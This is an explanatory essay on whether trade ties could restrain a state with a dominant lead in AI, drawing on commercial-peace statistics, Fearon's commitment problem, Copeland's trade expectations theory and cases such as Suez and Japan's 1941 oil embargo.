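# Economic Interdependence as a Restraint on a Dominant AI State

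## How could trade restrain a state that leads in AI?

Economic interdependence means ties of trade, investment, supply and labour that would be costly for both sides to break. The United States and the Netherlands have such a tie in chipmaking. American firms build some of the world's most capable AI systems, which run on advanced chips. Manufacturers make these chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print very fine circuits onto silicon. Only the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines, and the chipmakers TSMC, Samsung and Intel all rely on them, according to Mint's *AI’s Biggest Boom Set To Face Major Reality Check?* If the Dutch government stopped their export to the United States, the country could not buy them elsewhere, and ASML would lose American customers.

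Many politicians and scholars have believed that trade ties keep states peaceful, since a state that attacks its suppliers and customers also hurts itself. This is less clear for a state with a long lead in AI, which might gain an unusual amount by imposing its will on others and might one day use its machines to make at home what it now buys abroad.

A leading AI state is one whose firms or government hold the most capable AI systems and the most computing power to run them. The United States best fits that description today, followed by China. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for AI models, the two countries control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind the most advanced AI and produce all fifty of the top-ranked general-purpose models. A dominant AI state would have an advantage so large that others could not stop it from imposing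 its terms. No state has such an advantage now, and scholars disagree about whether any state could gain one.

### Sensitivity and vulnerability

Political scientists distinguish a state's sensitivity, the loss it suffers from a broken trade tie before it adjusts, from its vulnerability, the loss that remains after it has done what it can to replace the tie. They usually credit these terms to Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye's 1977 book *Power and Interdependence*.

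Suppose two countries each import 40% of their oil from the same seller, and the seller stops shipping. In the first month they suffer alike, with queues at petrol stations and factories on short hours, so they are equally sensitive to the cutoff. But one country has idle wells and a second seller who will ship at a slightly higher price, so a year later it pays a little more for oil and is otherwise unaffected. The other country is far more vulnerable because it has neither, and its factories are still on short hours a year later.

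Vulnerability usually restrains a state more than sensitivity does. A government that plans to provoke its supplier can first fill its storage tanks and sign contracts with other sellers to get through the shock. Sensitivity still matters when a government cannot wait, for example because it faces an election or the shortage would come during a war.

China is less vulnerable to the Dutch ban on exporting EUV chipmaking machines than the phrase "sole supplier" suggests. The ban has been in place since 2019, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, and China's chipmakers cannot buy the machines from anyone else. But older machines that use deep ultraviolet light are cheaper, easier to get and under looser controls, and chipmakers can use them to approach finer circuits by exposing the silicon several times. How much this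 reduces China's vulnerability depends on what the extra steps cost.

### Three things that trade might prevent

Restraint means a cost that makes a state refrain from coercion, aggression or treaty-breaking that it would otherwise choose. The last clause matters. If a government has no wish to bully anyone, then trade is not what holds it back, however much it trades. (Some writers on AI use the word more narrowly. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, mean by it a strategy in which the United States decides not to threaten the survival of its adversaries even if its AI systems would let it do so easily.)

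Most people have war in mind when they think of trade as a restraint. A commentary from the Singapore broadcaster CNA (2026) describes the belief that when capital moves freely and supply chains cross borders, nations should avoid conflict because of the damage to themselves. War interrupts trade almost automatically. Ships stop sailing, insurers withdraw, and governments seize enemy property, so an attacker can expect economic losses even if no one decides to punish it.

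Unlike war, coercion can go on without interrupting trade. The podcast interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* raises the worry that a dominant AI power might want another country's land, a military base, or a resource. A country that receives such a demand has to decide whether to cut trade in protest. If it needs the dominant state's AI services more than the dominant state needs its goods, it may give in and keep trading, and then the dominant state loses nothing by making the demand.

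Trade partners may also fail to notice when a state breaks an agreement on AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a scenario in which governments agree to slow the automation of their economies, but any country that cheats gains a decisive economic advantage. Trade partners could threaten to cut off a country that cheats, but they would have to detect the cheating first. As Patell and Guest point out, other states might need to track large amounts of computing power inside a rival's borders to be sure it had no secret AI systems, and few governments would welcome that.

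### The cost of rupture against the gain from defecting

In all of these cases, trade restrains a state as long as the loss it expects if its trade ties break, C, is larger than the gain it expects from defecting, G. Defecting means attacking, coercing or breaking the agreement, and G is measured relative to keeping the peace.

Suppose a state has a yearly income of 100. These numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

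| Situation | C | G | Does trade restrain the state? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 10 | 6 | Yes |
| It learns to make half its imports at home | 5 | 6 | No |
| The prize for defecting doubles | 10 | 12 | No |
| Both change a little | 8 | 9 | No |

The last row is easy to miss. Neither a fall in C to 8 nor a rise in G to 9 would have been harmful by itself, because the old prize was only 6 and the old cost was 10. Someone who watched only the trade figures, or only the progress of AI, would therefore have seen nothing to worry about.

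The test is crude, and it hides at least three complications.

C is an expectation, so it depends on how likely the state thinks its partners are to act. If a full rupture would cost the state 10 but it sees only an even chance that its partners would carry it out, C is 5 and the restraint has already failed, even though trade is unchanged. Partners have reason to hesitate because breaking the tie would hurt them too.

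The restraint also depends on how a rupture affects the country's leaders. A rupture that costs the country 10 may hurt them less, or even please some of their voters. CNA's commentary makes a related point about the "China shock", the effect of Chinese imports on American industry. Trade with China brought the United States very large gains overall, but the losses fell on particular groups of workers, whose anger then fed protectionism. A politician who answers to those workers may not mind losing that trade.

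The state's gain, G, depends on what it wants to do. Permanent supremacy over every rival would bring far more than forcing a tariff concession from a neighbour. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build AI far beyond human ability, argues that a commitment between states works only if it changes what each side stands to gain or lose, and that no realistic commitment can do that when a state's survival is at stake. If this is right, trade might stop a leading AI state from minor bullying but still fail to stop a bid for supremacy. Trade may not prevent even minor bullying, because partners are unlikely to sacrifice all their trade over a small grievance, so the state's expected loss, C, shrinks along with G.

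When G exceeds C, trade alone is no longer enough to stop the state from defecting, but armies, nuclear weapons, allies, law and its leaders' scruples may still hold it back.

### Why a promise made today may not hold

Suppose C is well above G now, but everyone expects the order to reverse in ten years. The political scientist James Fearon gave the classic account of why the trouble would start before then.

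In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments ever fight. War destroys things that both sides value, and they could in principle agree beforehand on whatever settlement it would produce. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later have the power and the incentive to break it, and both sides know this in advance.

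In a two-period example, a leading AI state agrees not to interfere in its neighbours' affairs, and in return they keep selling it machines and minerals. In the first period, the state would lose 10 if the trade stopped (C) and gain 6 by breaking the agreement (G), so it keeps its word whether or not it has good intentions. By the second period, its robots have replaced half of its imports and its lead in AI has doubled the prize. C is now 5 and G is 12, so the state would gain a net 7 by breaking the agreement. The neighbours can foresee this in the first period. Even if the government that signs is sincere, it cannot bind a later government that faces different incentives, so the neighbours have to treat the agreement as lasting only one period. They may refuse to sign it, or they may cut off the machines now, while doing so still hurts the state. In that second case, the prospect of the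 state's future independence has ended the trade early.

Fearon's own model concerns war, and it has the same shape. A rising state will be more likely to win a war in the next period than in this one, and no court or police force can hold it to a promise not to use its new strength. The most it can do to placate its declining rival is to hand over everything in dispute during the first period. If the coming shift in power is large compared with what war would cost the rival, even that is too little, and the rival attacks. (The exact condition, and what becomes of it when trade costs enter the model, depend on timing.)

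A declining state can choose war because it fears the peace it will have to accept once the other side has grown stronger. This can happen even if neither side misjudges anything or has secret ambitions, and even if the declining state doesn't fear an invasion. Fearon reads the war over Kuwait this way. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but an Iraq that controlled much more of the world's oil would have had great bargaining power over a country that relied on oil. In 1914 German leaders had a similar worry about the growth of Russian military power, and a Russian promise not to press its advantage in the Balkans would have been too plainly unenforceable to be worth proposing. Fearon thinks this logic made Berlin much more willing to risk a war, though he doesn't think it caused the First World War by itself.

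*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this reasoning to AI and predicts that commitment problems will add a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops AI far beyond human ability.

The commitment problem also makes a leading AI state's present conduct hard to interpret. Monteiro and Debs (2018) note in *An Economic Theory of War* that in Fearon's model and its best-known successor, a rising state does not start wars, because it wants peace while its power grows. Patell and Guest make the same point about reassurance, noting that an aggressive state could pretend to be restrained until it had a decisive advantage and then go back on its word. So if the leading AI state treats its trade partners well today, that is only weak evidence that it will do so once it no longer needs them.

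Patell and Guest are more hopeful than this might suggest, because rivals may doubt that AI can deliver a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would want to abuse it. Rivals may also expect to catch up. Given this uncertainty, a modest assurance might keep them from desperate measures, even if it would not satisfy a rival who was certain that the United States would gain such an advantage and abuse it.

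### Why AI might change both sides of the test

A state might lose less by breaking off trade if AI and robots could do work that it now pays foreigners to do. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe a future in which mining, manufacturing and farming become largely automatic and cheap solar power reduces the trade in energy. States come to treat one another as expendable, and diplomacy through trade loses its force. Critch and Tsimerman do not estimate how likely this scenario is. Ahmed and Chorev (2026), by contrast, argue in *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that leading powers will go on depending on outside resources and partners, and that this will be a formidable obstacle to turning an advantage in AI into dominance.

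AI could even raise C, at least for a time. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, by the research organisation Forethought, gives a toy calculation in which AI makes growth speed up and larger trading blocs grow faster than smaller ones. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it went its own way, the other three quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it, so leaving the trading system would cost more than it does today. But the calculation assumes that the whole world gets the technology at the same time, whereas a leading AI state would by definition get it first.

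The size of the prize is just as uncertain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some writers think the first state to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could take over the world. It also cites Fearon, who argues in more recent work that countermeasures could protect a rival's nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and others who think spies would soon wipe out any lead. A RAND report describes a similar split between those who expect rivals to copy and catch up, as they have with earlier technologies, and those who think an early leader could entrench itself for good. G is far larger if an early leader can entrench itself.

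Patell and Guest observe that if AI brings massive economic growth, sums that look very large today could seem trivial later. Losing trade worth a tenth of today's income would frighten any government, but the same absolute loss would be only a hundredth of an income ten times larger. The prize for which a state would risk that trade might also have grown by then, weakening the restraint further.

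### Four ties that could supply the cost

A leading AI state depends on the rest of the world in several ways, and each gives C a different source.

- **Inputs.** The state buys chips, chipmaking machines and minerals abroad. A few foreign firms and governments can cut these off on purpose, and the damage depends on how long it takes to build substitutes.
- **Customers.** Foreign buyers bring AI firms revenue that helps to pay for their next systems. Losing those buyers would hurt the firms first, and the government would feel it only through them.
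- **Researchers.** Many of the people who build AI systems were born in other countries. They can leave or decline to come, without any foreign government ordering it.
- **General trade.** This is everything else, from food and medicines to cars. It is the largest of the four, and no single partner can cut it off. Economists measure what it is worth by the gains from trade, the income a country would lose if it stopped trading altogether.

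## Does trade make states less likely to fight?

Montesquieu argued in the eighteenth century that trade brings peace because it makes two nations depend on each other, since one has an interest in buying and the other in selling. The modern version, which political scientists call the commercial peace, is that trade and investment between states make war between them less likely. Political scientists disagree about why this would be true, and their explanations lead to different predictions for a state far stronger than its partners.

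### Lost income

The British journalist Norman Angell wrote the best-known account in *The Great Illusion*, a few years before the First World War. He argued that conquest no longer paid. An army could empty the vaults of a foreign capital, but the collapse of credit would also ruin merchants and banks in its own country that had lent money there. Annexing a province brought little, because its farms and factories still belonged to the people who lived there. People often remember the book for predicting that war had become impossible, but on Angell's argument a government could still start a war if it failed to see that conquest didn't pay.

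Gartzke, Li and Boehmer (2001), in *Investing in the Peace*, doubt that the fear of lost income prevents many wars. In their example, states A and B both want a prize worth $100 and have an even chance of winning it by force. War would cost A $20 and B between $0 and $40, but only B knows its own cost. A offers B a share of the prize, and B can accept it or fight. A bases its offer on B's average cost of $20, which would make war worth $50 minus $20 to B, so it offers $30. B fights if its cost is below $20.

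Now suppose they also trade, and peace brings each of them another $10. B should be more willing to accept, but A knows that and cuts its offer to $20. The same types of B fight as before, so trade has not made war less likely, and A has in effect taken B's gain from trade.

Gartzke and colleagues call this a general result for symmetric bargains, but in the example it depends on how A picks its offer. If A instead chooses the offer that brings it the most on average, trade does matter:

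| Who gains $10 from the trade | A's best offer to B | Chance of war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | $40 | 25% |
| Both | $40 | 0% |
| Only A | $45 | 12.5% |
| Only B | $35 | 12.5% |

When A has trade income to lose, it is less willing to risk war by making a low offer. When only B has trade income to lose, war is still less likely than without trade, but B gets a worse deal. A dominant AI state and a small partner would be close to the second case. The dominant state would also have much better than even odds in a war, which would lower its offer further. The prospect of losing trade income could therefore keep the peace between them but do little to stop the stronger state from dictating terms. Albert Hirschman wrote the classic account of that kind of leverage in 1945.

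### Signals sent through markets

Gartzke and colleagues think that trade and investment keep the peace in another way, by helping states show their resolve. Wars often start because neither side knows how far the other will go, and each has a reason to exaggerate how far it would go itself. A state can show that it is serious by accepting a loss that a bluffer would not, such as breaking a valuable economic tie. States without such ties have fewer ways to prove their resolve short of fighting.

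Their main case is the Agadir crisis of 1911. France sent troops to Fez in Morocco, Germany demanded compensation, and by July war looked close. French and British investors and banks then began to withdraw funds from Germany. By September this had caused a financial crisis that threatened Germany's ability to keep the mark convertible into gold, and in November Germany accepted a French protectorate in Morocco.

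In the Suez crisis of 1956, the United States sent the signal, and it was much stronger than Britain. Britain and France attacked Egypt on 31 October to take back the canal. On 5 November the United States began selling pounds, and it told Britain that it would keep selling them and block British access to the International Monetary Fund unless Britain withdrew. Britain ordered a ceasefire the next day.

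Most people would say the Suez crisis ended well, but it shows how the mechanism changes when one side is far stronger. The United States could hurt Britain while losing little itself. A state that loses almost nothing by breaking an economic tie proves little about its resolve, though it proves that it can do harm. Its partner can still learn enough from this to give in and avoid a war.

Signals also do nothing about the commitment problem, since a state that gives up valuable trade shows only how much it cares about the dispute today. Gartzke and colleagues openly set this problem aside and deal only with uncertainty, another of the reasons Fearon gave for war between rational states.

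James Morrow argued in 1999 that the deterrent effect of trade is likely to be modest, because anything that makes one side more reluctant to fight makes the other side bolder. Firms also avoid trading where they expect a war, so the pairs of states most likely to fight already have little trade to lose.

### Groups that profit from peace

Governments answer to people at home, and some of those people earn their living from foreign trade. Etel Solingen argues that coalitions of such people can form ties with their counterparts in neighbouring countries, until governments across a region no longer want the things they might have fought over. McDonald, in *The Invisible Hand of Peace*, attributes peace to private property and free trade, and finds that this capitalist peace has historically been stronger than the peace among democracies.

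Here too, trade affects unequal partners unevenly. If a small country sells half its exports to a dominant AI state, its exporters, their workers and their banks all have reason to press for a settlement on almost any terms. Inside the dominant state, few voters depend on that one partner, and some may have lost jobs to its exports. Paul Papayoanou makes the related point that business interests make it harder for states content with the status quo to stand up to an expansionist state they trade with. On this account, trade would restrain the dominant state less than it would restrain its partners from resisting it.

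### What the regressions count

Most statistical tests of the commercial peace study pairs of states, called dyads, and treat each pair in each year as one observation. Researchers record how much the pair traded and whether it had a militarized dispute, in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against the other. They then estimate how the chance of a dispute changes with trade, holding constant factors such as distance, alliances and relative power.

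Disputes between states are rare, and most are not wars. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, count 2,390 conflicts in 536,381 dyad-years between 1950 and 2000, or 0.45%. Only 453 of those were wars. Their count excludes disputes that involved only threats, which many other studies include.

John Oneal and Bruce Russett have done the most to build the case for the commercial peace. In their book *Triangulating Peace* (2001), which covers 1885 to 1992, the yearly chance of a dispute is 43% lower than in a typical pair if both states depend economically on their trade with each other. The chance is 33% lower for a more democratic pair, 24% lower for a pair that shares membership of many international organisations, and 71% lower when all three conditions hold. Oneal and Russett measure dependence by dividing a pair's trade by each country's national income and using the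 lower figure, because they reason that the less dependent state is freer to start a dispute.

Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, studied 14,341 dyad-years from 1870 to 1938, including 270 militarized disputes and 14 wars. Low to moderate interdependence went with fewer disputes, but extensive interdependence went with more, whether the dependence was equal or lopsided. Interdependence had no influence on whether pairs of states went to war. Barbieri's later book *The Liberal Illusion* (2002) warns policymakers against relying on trade to keep the peace.

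Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Barbieri starts from the share of a country's trade that is with one partner, while Oneal and Russett start from trade with that partner as a share of income. Suppose country X's foreign trade equals 4% of its income and half of that trade is with its neighbour. That tie makes up 50% of X's trade but 2% of its income. Country Y's foreign trade equals its whole income and a tenth of it is with one partner, so that tie makes up 10% on both measures. X's tie is therefore five times as strong as Y's by share of trade, but a fifth as strong by share of income. Share of income is the better guide to restraint, since a government weighs what it would lose against everything else it has.

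Whether trade appears to reduce conflict also depends on a judgement about which pairs of states to count. In *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*, Russett and Oneal (1999) reran their critics' models on 1950 to 1992. They found no relationship between trade and peace across all pairs. The benefit appeared only among "politically relevant" pairs, meaning neighbours and pairs that include a major power. This makes some sense. Bolivia and Botswana hardly trade, but they are at peace because they have no means or reason to fight, and thousands of such pairs can hide any effect trade has elsewhere.

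Gartzke and colleagues studied politically relevant pairs of states from 1951 to 1985 and added measures of investment. An average neighbouring pair had a 1.05% chance of a new dispute in a given year. When foreign investment and openness to capital were one standard deviation higher, the chance fell to 0.28%. That estimate uses only 2,133 of the 20,990 pair-years, because data were missing for the rest. In the larger samples, the usual trade measure made no significant difference.

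### Does trade bring peace, or peace trade?

Firms trade less with countries that their own country may soon fight, so countries at peace with each other would trade more even if trade did not make war less likely. The effect is large today. In *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade*, Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui (2026) estimate that worsening relations over the past decade have put about $334 billion of trade at risk, half of it between the United States and China.

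Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny (2004) estimated the effects of trade and conflict on each other simultaneously and reported that conflict reduces trade but trade does not reduce conflict. In *Trade Does Promote Peace*, Hegre, Oneal and Russett (2010) replied to this study and another with the same finding. Big countries and close neighbours both trade more and fight more, so a model that leaves out size or distance can hide trade's peaceful effect. When they added these variables, the effect reappeared. The reply is persuasive on this narrow point, but the exact size of an effect is unreliable when the effect appears or disappears with one control variable.

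Oneal and Russett also tried to establish whether trade comes before peace or follows it. In *Causes of Peace* (2001), they found that two states' past trade helps to predict their disputes, especially fatal ones, even after accounting for their past disputes. But a third factor, such as a slow improvement in relations, could raise trade first and end disputes later.

A cleaner test needs something that changes trade and affects the chance of war only through trade. *The "Peace Dividend" of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the spread of air freight between 1962 and 2014. Lithuania is about 14,000 kilometres from Iraq by sea but less than 3,000 by air, while Germany and Norway already had a short sea route. Cheaper flights therefore increased trade more for pairs like Lithuania and Iraq, for reasons that had nothing to do with their politics. According to CSIS's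 *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, a Washington think tank's summary that one of the researchers co-wrote, doubling a pair's trade this way cut its chance of militarized conflict by about 30%, with the largest effects in East and Southeast Asia. This is better evidence than the older regressions, though it would mislead if air travel also calmed relations in other ways, for instance by carrying more students and migrants between the same countries.

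Other recent work gives more qualified support. Kim (2023), in *Trade and Peace Revisited*, finds evidence for the commercial peace but says that the literature has not settled whether trade between two states reduces conflict and that estimates remain highly sensitive to the model. Ito, in *Trade and War, Revisited*, finds that trade is linked to peace between democracies, but that the link is weak or almost absent when one of the two states is authoritarian. This suggests that trade may do little to prevent conflict between the United States and China.

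### Trade with one partner and trade with everyone

Martin and colleagues distinguish trade between two states from their trade with everyone else. In their model, a dispute is less likely to become a war the more the two sides would lose by fighting, including trade. Trade with the rest of the world reduces that loss, because a state that buys from forty countries can replace one of them.

They first checked that fighting does hurt trade between the two sides. It fell by at least 22% during a conflict and took about 17 years to recover, while trade with third countries barely changed. They then asked what the chance of conflict would have been in 2000 if trade had stayed at its 1970 level. For pairs of countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart, the estimates were:

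| Trade levels assumed | Yearly chance of conflict |
| --- | --- |
| As they were in 2000 | 4.46% |
| The pair's own trade back at its 1970 level | 4.81% |
| Trade with everyone else back at its 1970 level | 3.41% |
| Both back at their 1970 levels | 3.67% |

Thirty years of growing trade raised the risk of conflict between close neighbours by about a fifth. More trade within a pair lowered the risk, but more trade with other countries raised it by more. The median pair's own trade rose by 154% relative to income, which lowered the chance of conflict by only about 7%, far less than the work of Feng and colleagues would suggest for a doubling of trade.

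The finding about trade within the pair is the weaker of the study's two findings. In the preferred model it is significant only at the 10% level, and it disappears when each pair is compared with itself over time. Martin and colleagues attribute this to poor trade data for countries that fight. Jong-Wha Lee and Ju Hyun Pyun, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Free Trade and Peace* (2019), directly challenge the other finding, about openness to the world. Using 243,225 observations from the same years, they found that such openness also promotes peace, more so between distant countries.

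If Martin and colleagues are right, a leading AI state with many suppliers has little to fear from any one of them. It would suffer much only if it lost many partners at once, or a supplier that no one else could replace. Martin and colleagues also find that trade hardly raises or lowers the chance of conflict between countries more than 2,000 kilometres apart, which suggests that it may do little to prevent conflict between the United States and China.

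### 1914

The First World War is the hardest case for the theory that trade makes states less likely to fight. Britain, France and Germany went to war in August 1914 after decades of rising openness to trade. Britain was Germany's largest customer, and all three countries had committed to keeping their currencies convertible into gold. Financial pressure had helped to end the Agadir crisis three years earlier.

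Defenders of the commercial peace reply that it is a claim about odds. In *The Evidence on Trade and Peace* (2023), an exchange on a trade-law blog, the economist Chris Auld says that trade greatly reduces the chance of conflict without removing it, and that anecdotes cannot overturn this. Defenders can also point out that the First World War began between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, which had less trade to lose by 1914 because Austria-Hungary had closed its border to Serbian livestock in 1906 and Serbia had found other buyers. Alliances then pulled in states that had much more trade to lose.

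Part of Angell's argument also holds. The war ruined its winners' finances, much as he said it would. But his readers had taken comfort from the idea that governments would foresee this, and governments either did not foresee it or thought something else mattered more.

Critics think the outbreak of war in 1914 fits a wider pattern in which trade fails to prevent war. Barbieri finds no sign, in data covering these years, that trade ties made war less likely. If Fearon is right about Germany's fear of Russia, trade could have done little to stop the war, because waiting looked worse to Germany than fighting. Dale Copeland argues that dependence on trade can even push a state towards war if it expects to be cut off.

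Timing also helps explain why financial signals worked in 1911 but not in 1914. In the Agadir crisis of 1911, the pressure had about four months to take effect. In 1914, less than two weeks passed between Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia and Britain's entry into the war.

If trade cuts the yearly risk of conflict by 30 or 40%, the world as a whole will have noticeably fewer wars. That reduction is a poor defence against a single dominant AI state, because if trade failed to restrain it even once, the damage could be permanent.

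### From ordinary pairs to one dominant state

The regressions describe pairs in which neither state could dictate terms to the whole world. Even if the results are correct, they give little reason to expect trade to make conflict less likely between a dominant state and a partner. Suppose that trade between the two is worth 0.2% of the dominant state's income and 20% of the partner's. Oneal and Russett's measure uses the lower figure, so it treats the pair as barely interdependent. The 43% reduction applies to pairs in which both states depend on the trade.

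The dominant state might still have a peaceful record. *The Kantian Peace* (Oneal and Russett 1999) finds that disputes are less likely when one state is much more powerful than the other. A natural explanation is that the weaker state gives way before either side turns to force. The data count that as peace, so a country that handed over a military base under pressure would look the same as one that had faced no pressure.

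Data on militarized disputes also leave out economic coercion. At Suez the United States sold British pounds and so forced Britain to abandon a war. A threat to a country's currency is not a militarized dispute, and neither is a threat to cut off its chips or its access to AI services. Trade may even encourage such threats. Gartzke and Dong-Joon Jo found in 2000 that pairs of liberal states had fewer militarized conflicts than other pairs but more conflicts of other kinds. If trade mostly shifts conflict from military to other means, then a dominant AI state with many trade ties would be less likely to attack its partners and more likely to coerce them economically.

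To find out whether trade restrains that kind of conduct, researchers would have to count demands and concessions, including the concessions weaker states make before anyone asks. Records of military disputes do not include either.

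## When does dependence provoke a state instead of restraining it?

Trade gives a state a reason to keep the peace only if it expects the trade to continue. A state that needs foreign oil and believes its supplier is about to stop selling has much less to lose by fighting, and it may decide to take the oil while it still has fuel for its ships. The political scientist Dale Copeland built his trade expectations theory on this point, in a 1996 article and then in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015).

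### Trade expectations theory

Copeland's argument has five steps.

1. Leaders of great powers care most about their state's long-term security, which depends on how strong its economy is compared with its rivals' economies.
2. Trade makes an economy richer but also more specialised, so a state that loses its trade can end up poorer than if it had never traded.
3. Leaders therefore judge trade by what they expect to buy and sell in the coming years, whatever they buy and sell today.
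4. If they expect the trade to continue, peace makes their state stronger, and they behave moderately to keep it.
5. If they expect a cutoff that diplomacy cannot prevent, they also expect their state to decline, and war may look better than waiting.

Hu (2021), in a Chinese review of the book, notes that the first step leaves out a lot. Leaders in Copeland's theory do not pursue welfare, social cohesion or honour for their own sake.

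Copeland's reply to three reviews of the book, in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016), illustrates the second step. A country that does not trade has an income of 100. Trade raises this to 110, and its industries reorganise around imported materials. If its partner then stops trading, income falls to 85. Copeland counts the whole drop of 25 as the country's dependence. The same trade raises the partner's income from 100 to 107, and losing it would reduce that income to 95, so the partner's dependence is only 12.

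Patrick Shea, one of the reviewers, objects that the country would not stay at 85. It could rebuild the industries it had given up and return to 100, so its vulnerability is 10 even though its sensitivity is 25. Copeland replies that by then its rivals might have grown to 115 or 130. Similarly, a state that took five years to replace its chipmaking machines might recover its income but lose its lead in AI.

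Dependence and expectations combine in four ways, and Copeland discusses an example of each:

| | Expects trade to continue or grow | Expects to lose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **High dependence** | Strong reason for peace: Japan in the 1920s | Strong reason to act before supplies run out: Japan in 1941 |
| **Low dependence** | Some reason for peace if the state hopes for much more trade: the Soviet Union in 1972–74 | That reason for peace disappears: disputes in the US Congress undermined Soviet hopes of trade, which Copeland says led to a new round of Cold War struggle |

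In each row the state is the same and only its expectations change. Germany before 1914 also had high dependence and poor expectations. It traded heavily, but on Copeland's reading its leaders believed other powers were preparing to shut it out, so the trade did little to restrain them.

A state's efforts to protect its trade can also make it more pessimistic about future trade. If it builds a navy to guard its shipping, its partners may become alarmed and restrict trade, which confirms the fear that led it to build the navy. Copeland calls this a trade-security spiral. He thinks most governments see the danger and stay moderate to avoid it.

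### Japan's oil, 1940–41

Copeland discusses Japan at greater length than any other case. In the 1920s, Japan signed arms-control agreements with the United States and traded heavily with it. Then the Depression began, and the United States raised tariffs in 1930. In an interview on Bloomberg's *How a Trade War With China Could Become a Hot War* (2025), Copeland says that Japan lost two thirds of its trade in a year and a half and blames the tariffs, though the Depression would have reduced Japan's trade even without them. Japan invaded Manchuria in September 1931.

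By 1941 the United States produced more than 60% of the world's oil and supplied about 80% of Japan's oil imports, according to Defense Media Network's *The “Noose Around Japan’s Neck*. Japan tried to make fuel from coal and largely failed, while Germany had more success. The United States tightened its restrictions in stages:

| Date | Japan | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 1940 | Is in the third year of its war in China | Lets the 1911 commercial treaty lapse |
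| July 1940 | Adopts a policy of expansion to the south | Restricts aviation fuel and the best scrap metal |
| September 1940 | Enters northern Indochina and signs a pact with Germany and Italy | Bans exports of scrap iron and steel |
| July 1941 | Occupies southern Indochina | Freezes Japanese assets |
| August 1941 | Starts living off its oil reserves | Lets no more oil go to Japan |

At the end of July the navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, told the emperor that Japan had enough oil for about two years, or eighteen months if it went to war. JACAR, Japan's digital archive of historical records, holds a September speech in which the war minister told students to economise because of the embargo.

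Japan had two years of oil, but it needed that oil to capture more, so each month spent on talks left it less able to fight. American shipyards were also building a fleet that Japan could not match. Copeland estimates that the embargo was making Japan decline by about 20% a year.

The nearest replacement was in the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. Japan's planners assumed that the United States would resist an attack there, and that the American fleet at Pearl Harbor would threaten their forces as they moved south. Friar Musings' *From Dialogue to War* recounts that Japan's leaders set a deadline of early December for negotiations at an imperial conference on 5 November. On 1 December they approved war, and six days later Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

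### Did the embargo cause the war?

Copeland accepts that, even with American oil, Japan was determined to attack either the Soviet Union to the north or the European colonies to the south. In his account, Roosevelt came close to a deal with Japan three times but drew back because a Japan with enough oil would have attacked the Soviet Union while it was fighting for survival against Germany. Shea asks how trade expectations then affected the chance of war. Copeland replies that they explain why Japan fought the United States, a far stronger economy that it could have avoided fighting. This is a narrower result than the theory seems to promise, since on this account the embargo changed the target of an already aggressive state.

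In other accounts, the embargo was less deliberate. Roosevelt's freeze allowed officials to release money for some oil. The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy* attributes the complete cutoff to Dean Acheson, a State Department official, and reports that Roosevelt let it stand, apparently because he feared looking like an appeaser. If so, Japan's leaders faced a harsher threat than the president had first intended. In Ryohei Nakagawa's account, the turning points came in Europe. Japan's pact with Germany in September 1940 settled Roosevelt's attitude, and Germany's attack on the Soviet Union in June 1941 freed him to act on it.

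Many historians instead attribute the war to politics inside Japan, where militarists gained power after 1930. Copeland answers that Shidehara, the foreign minister associated with the moderate 1920s, was still in office when Japan invaded Manchuria, and that supporters of a deal led the talks through most of 1941. Benjamin Fordham, another reviewer, points out that assassinations and other pressures had already removed people who might have accepted a smaller role for Japan. The leaders who remained chose a war that many of them expected to lose.

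Richard Maass, the third reviewer, doubts that Japan was acting defensively at all. For half a century its leaders had wanted to dominate Manchuria, and a state's fear of decline is hard to distinguish from a desire for more power.

### Copeland's choice of cases

Copeland examines forty periods between 1790 and 1991. By his count, trade expectations help explain 65% of them, and 87% of the thirty where trade played an important role. The liberal argument that states keep the peace to protect their income from trade helps explain only 7%.

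Fordham's main objection is that every period Copeland studies contains or leads up to a crisis or war. Copeland leaves out long stretches of calm, such as Anglo-American relations after the Venezuelan boundary crisis of 1895–96, where the liberal argument might do best. Fordham also complains that the book never defines a great power. It counts China as one in the Opium War of 1839–42 but not in the Korean War. It also divides the Cold War into eleven periods while treating the Napoleonic Wars as one.

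Copeland has good answers to the smaller complaints. Dropping the two disputed Sino-Japanese wars, neither of which supports his theory, would raise its score, as would counting each Napoleonic war separately. The main objection remains that his percentages measure how often poor expectations preceded a conflict, but not how often a dependent state expected a cutoff and kept the peace anyway. China since 2022 is one such case so far, at least for advanced chips.

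Expectations are also hard to measure. Copeland infers them from leaders' private records, which is reasonable, but Monteiro and Debs, citing Jack Snyder's review of his book, object that he does not trace them to objective features of the international system. This makes it hard to predict when a state will turn pessimistic. Shea adds that, on Copeland's theory, Japan should have attacked before the oil stopped. Copeland answers that Japan tried diplomacy first and chose war once it saw no hope of getting the oil back. This is plausible, but it lets the theory fit an attack either before or after a cutoff.

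### A threat to withhold chipmaking tools

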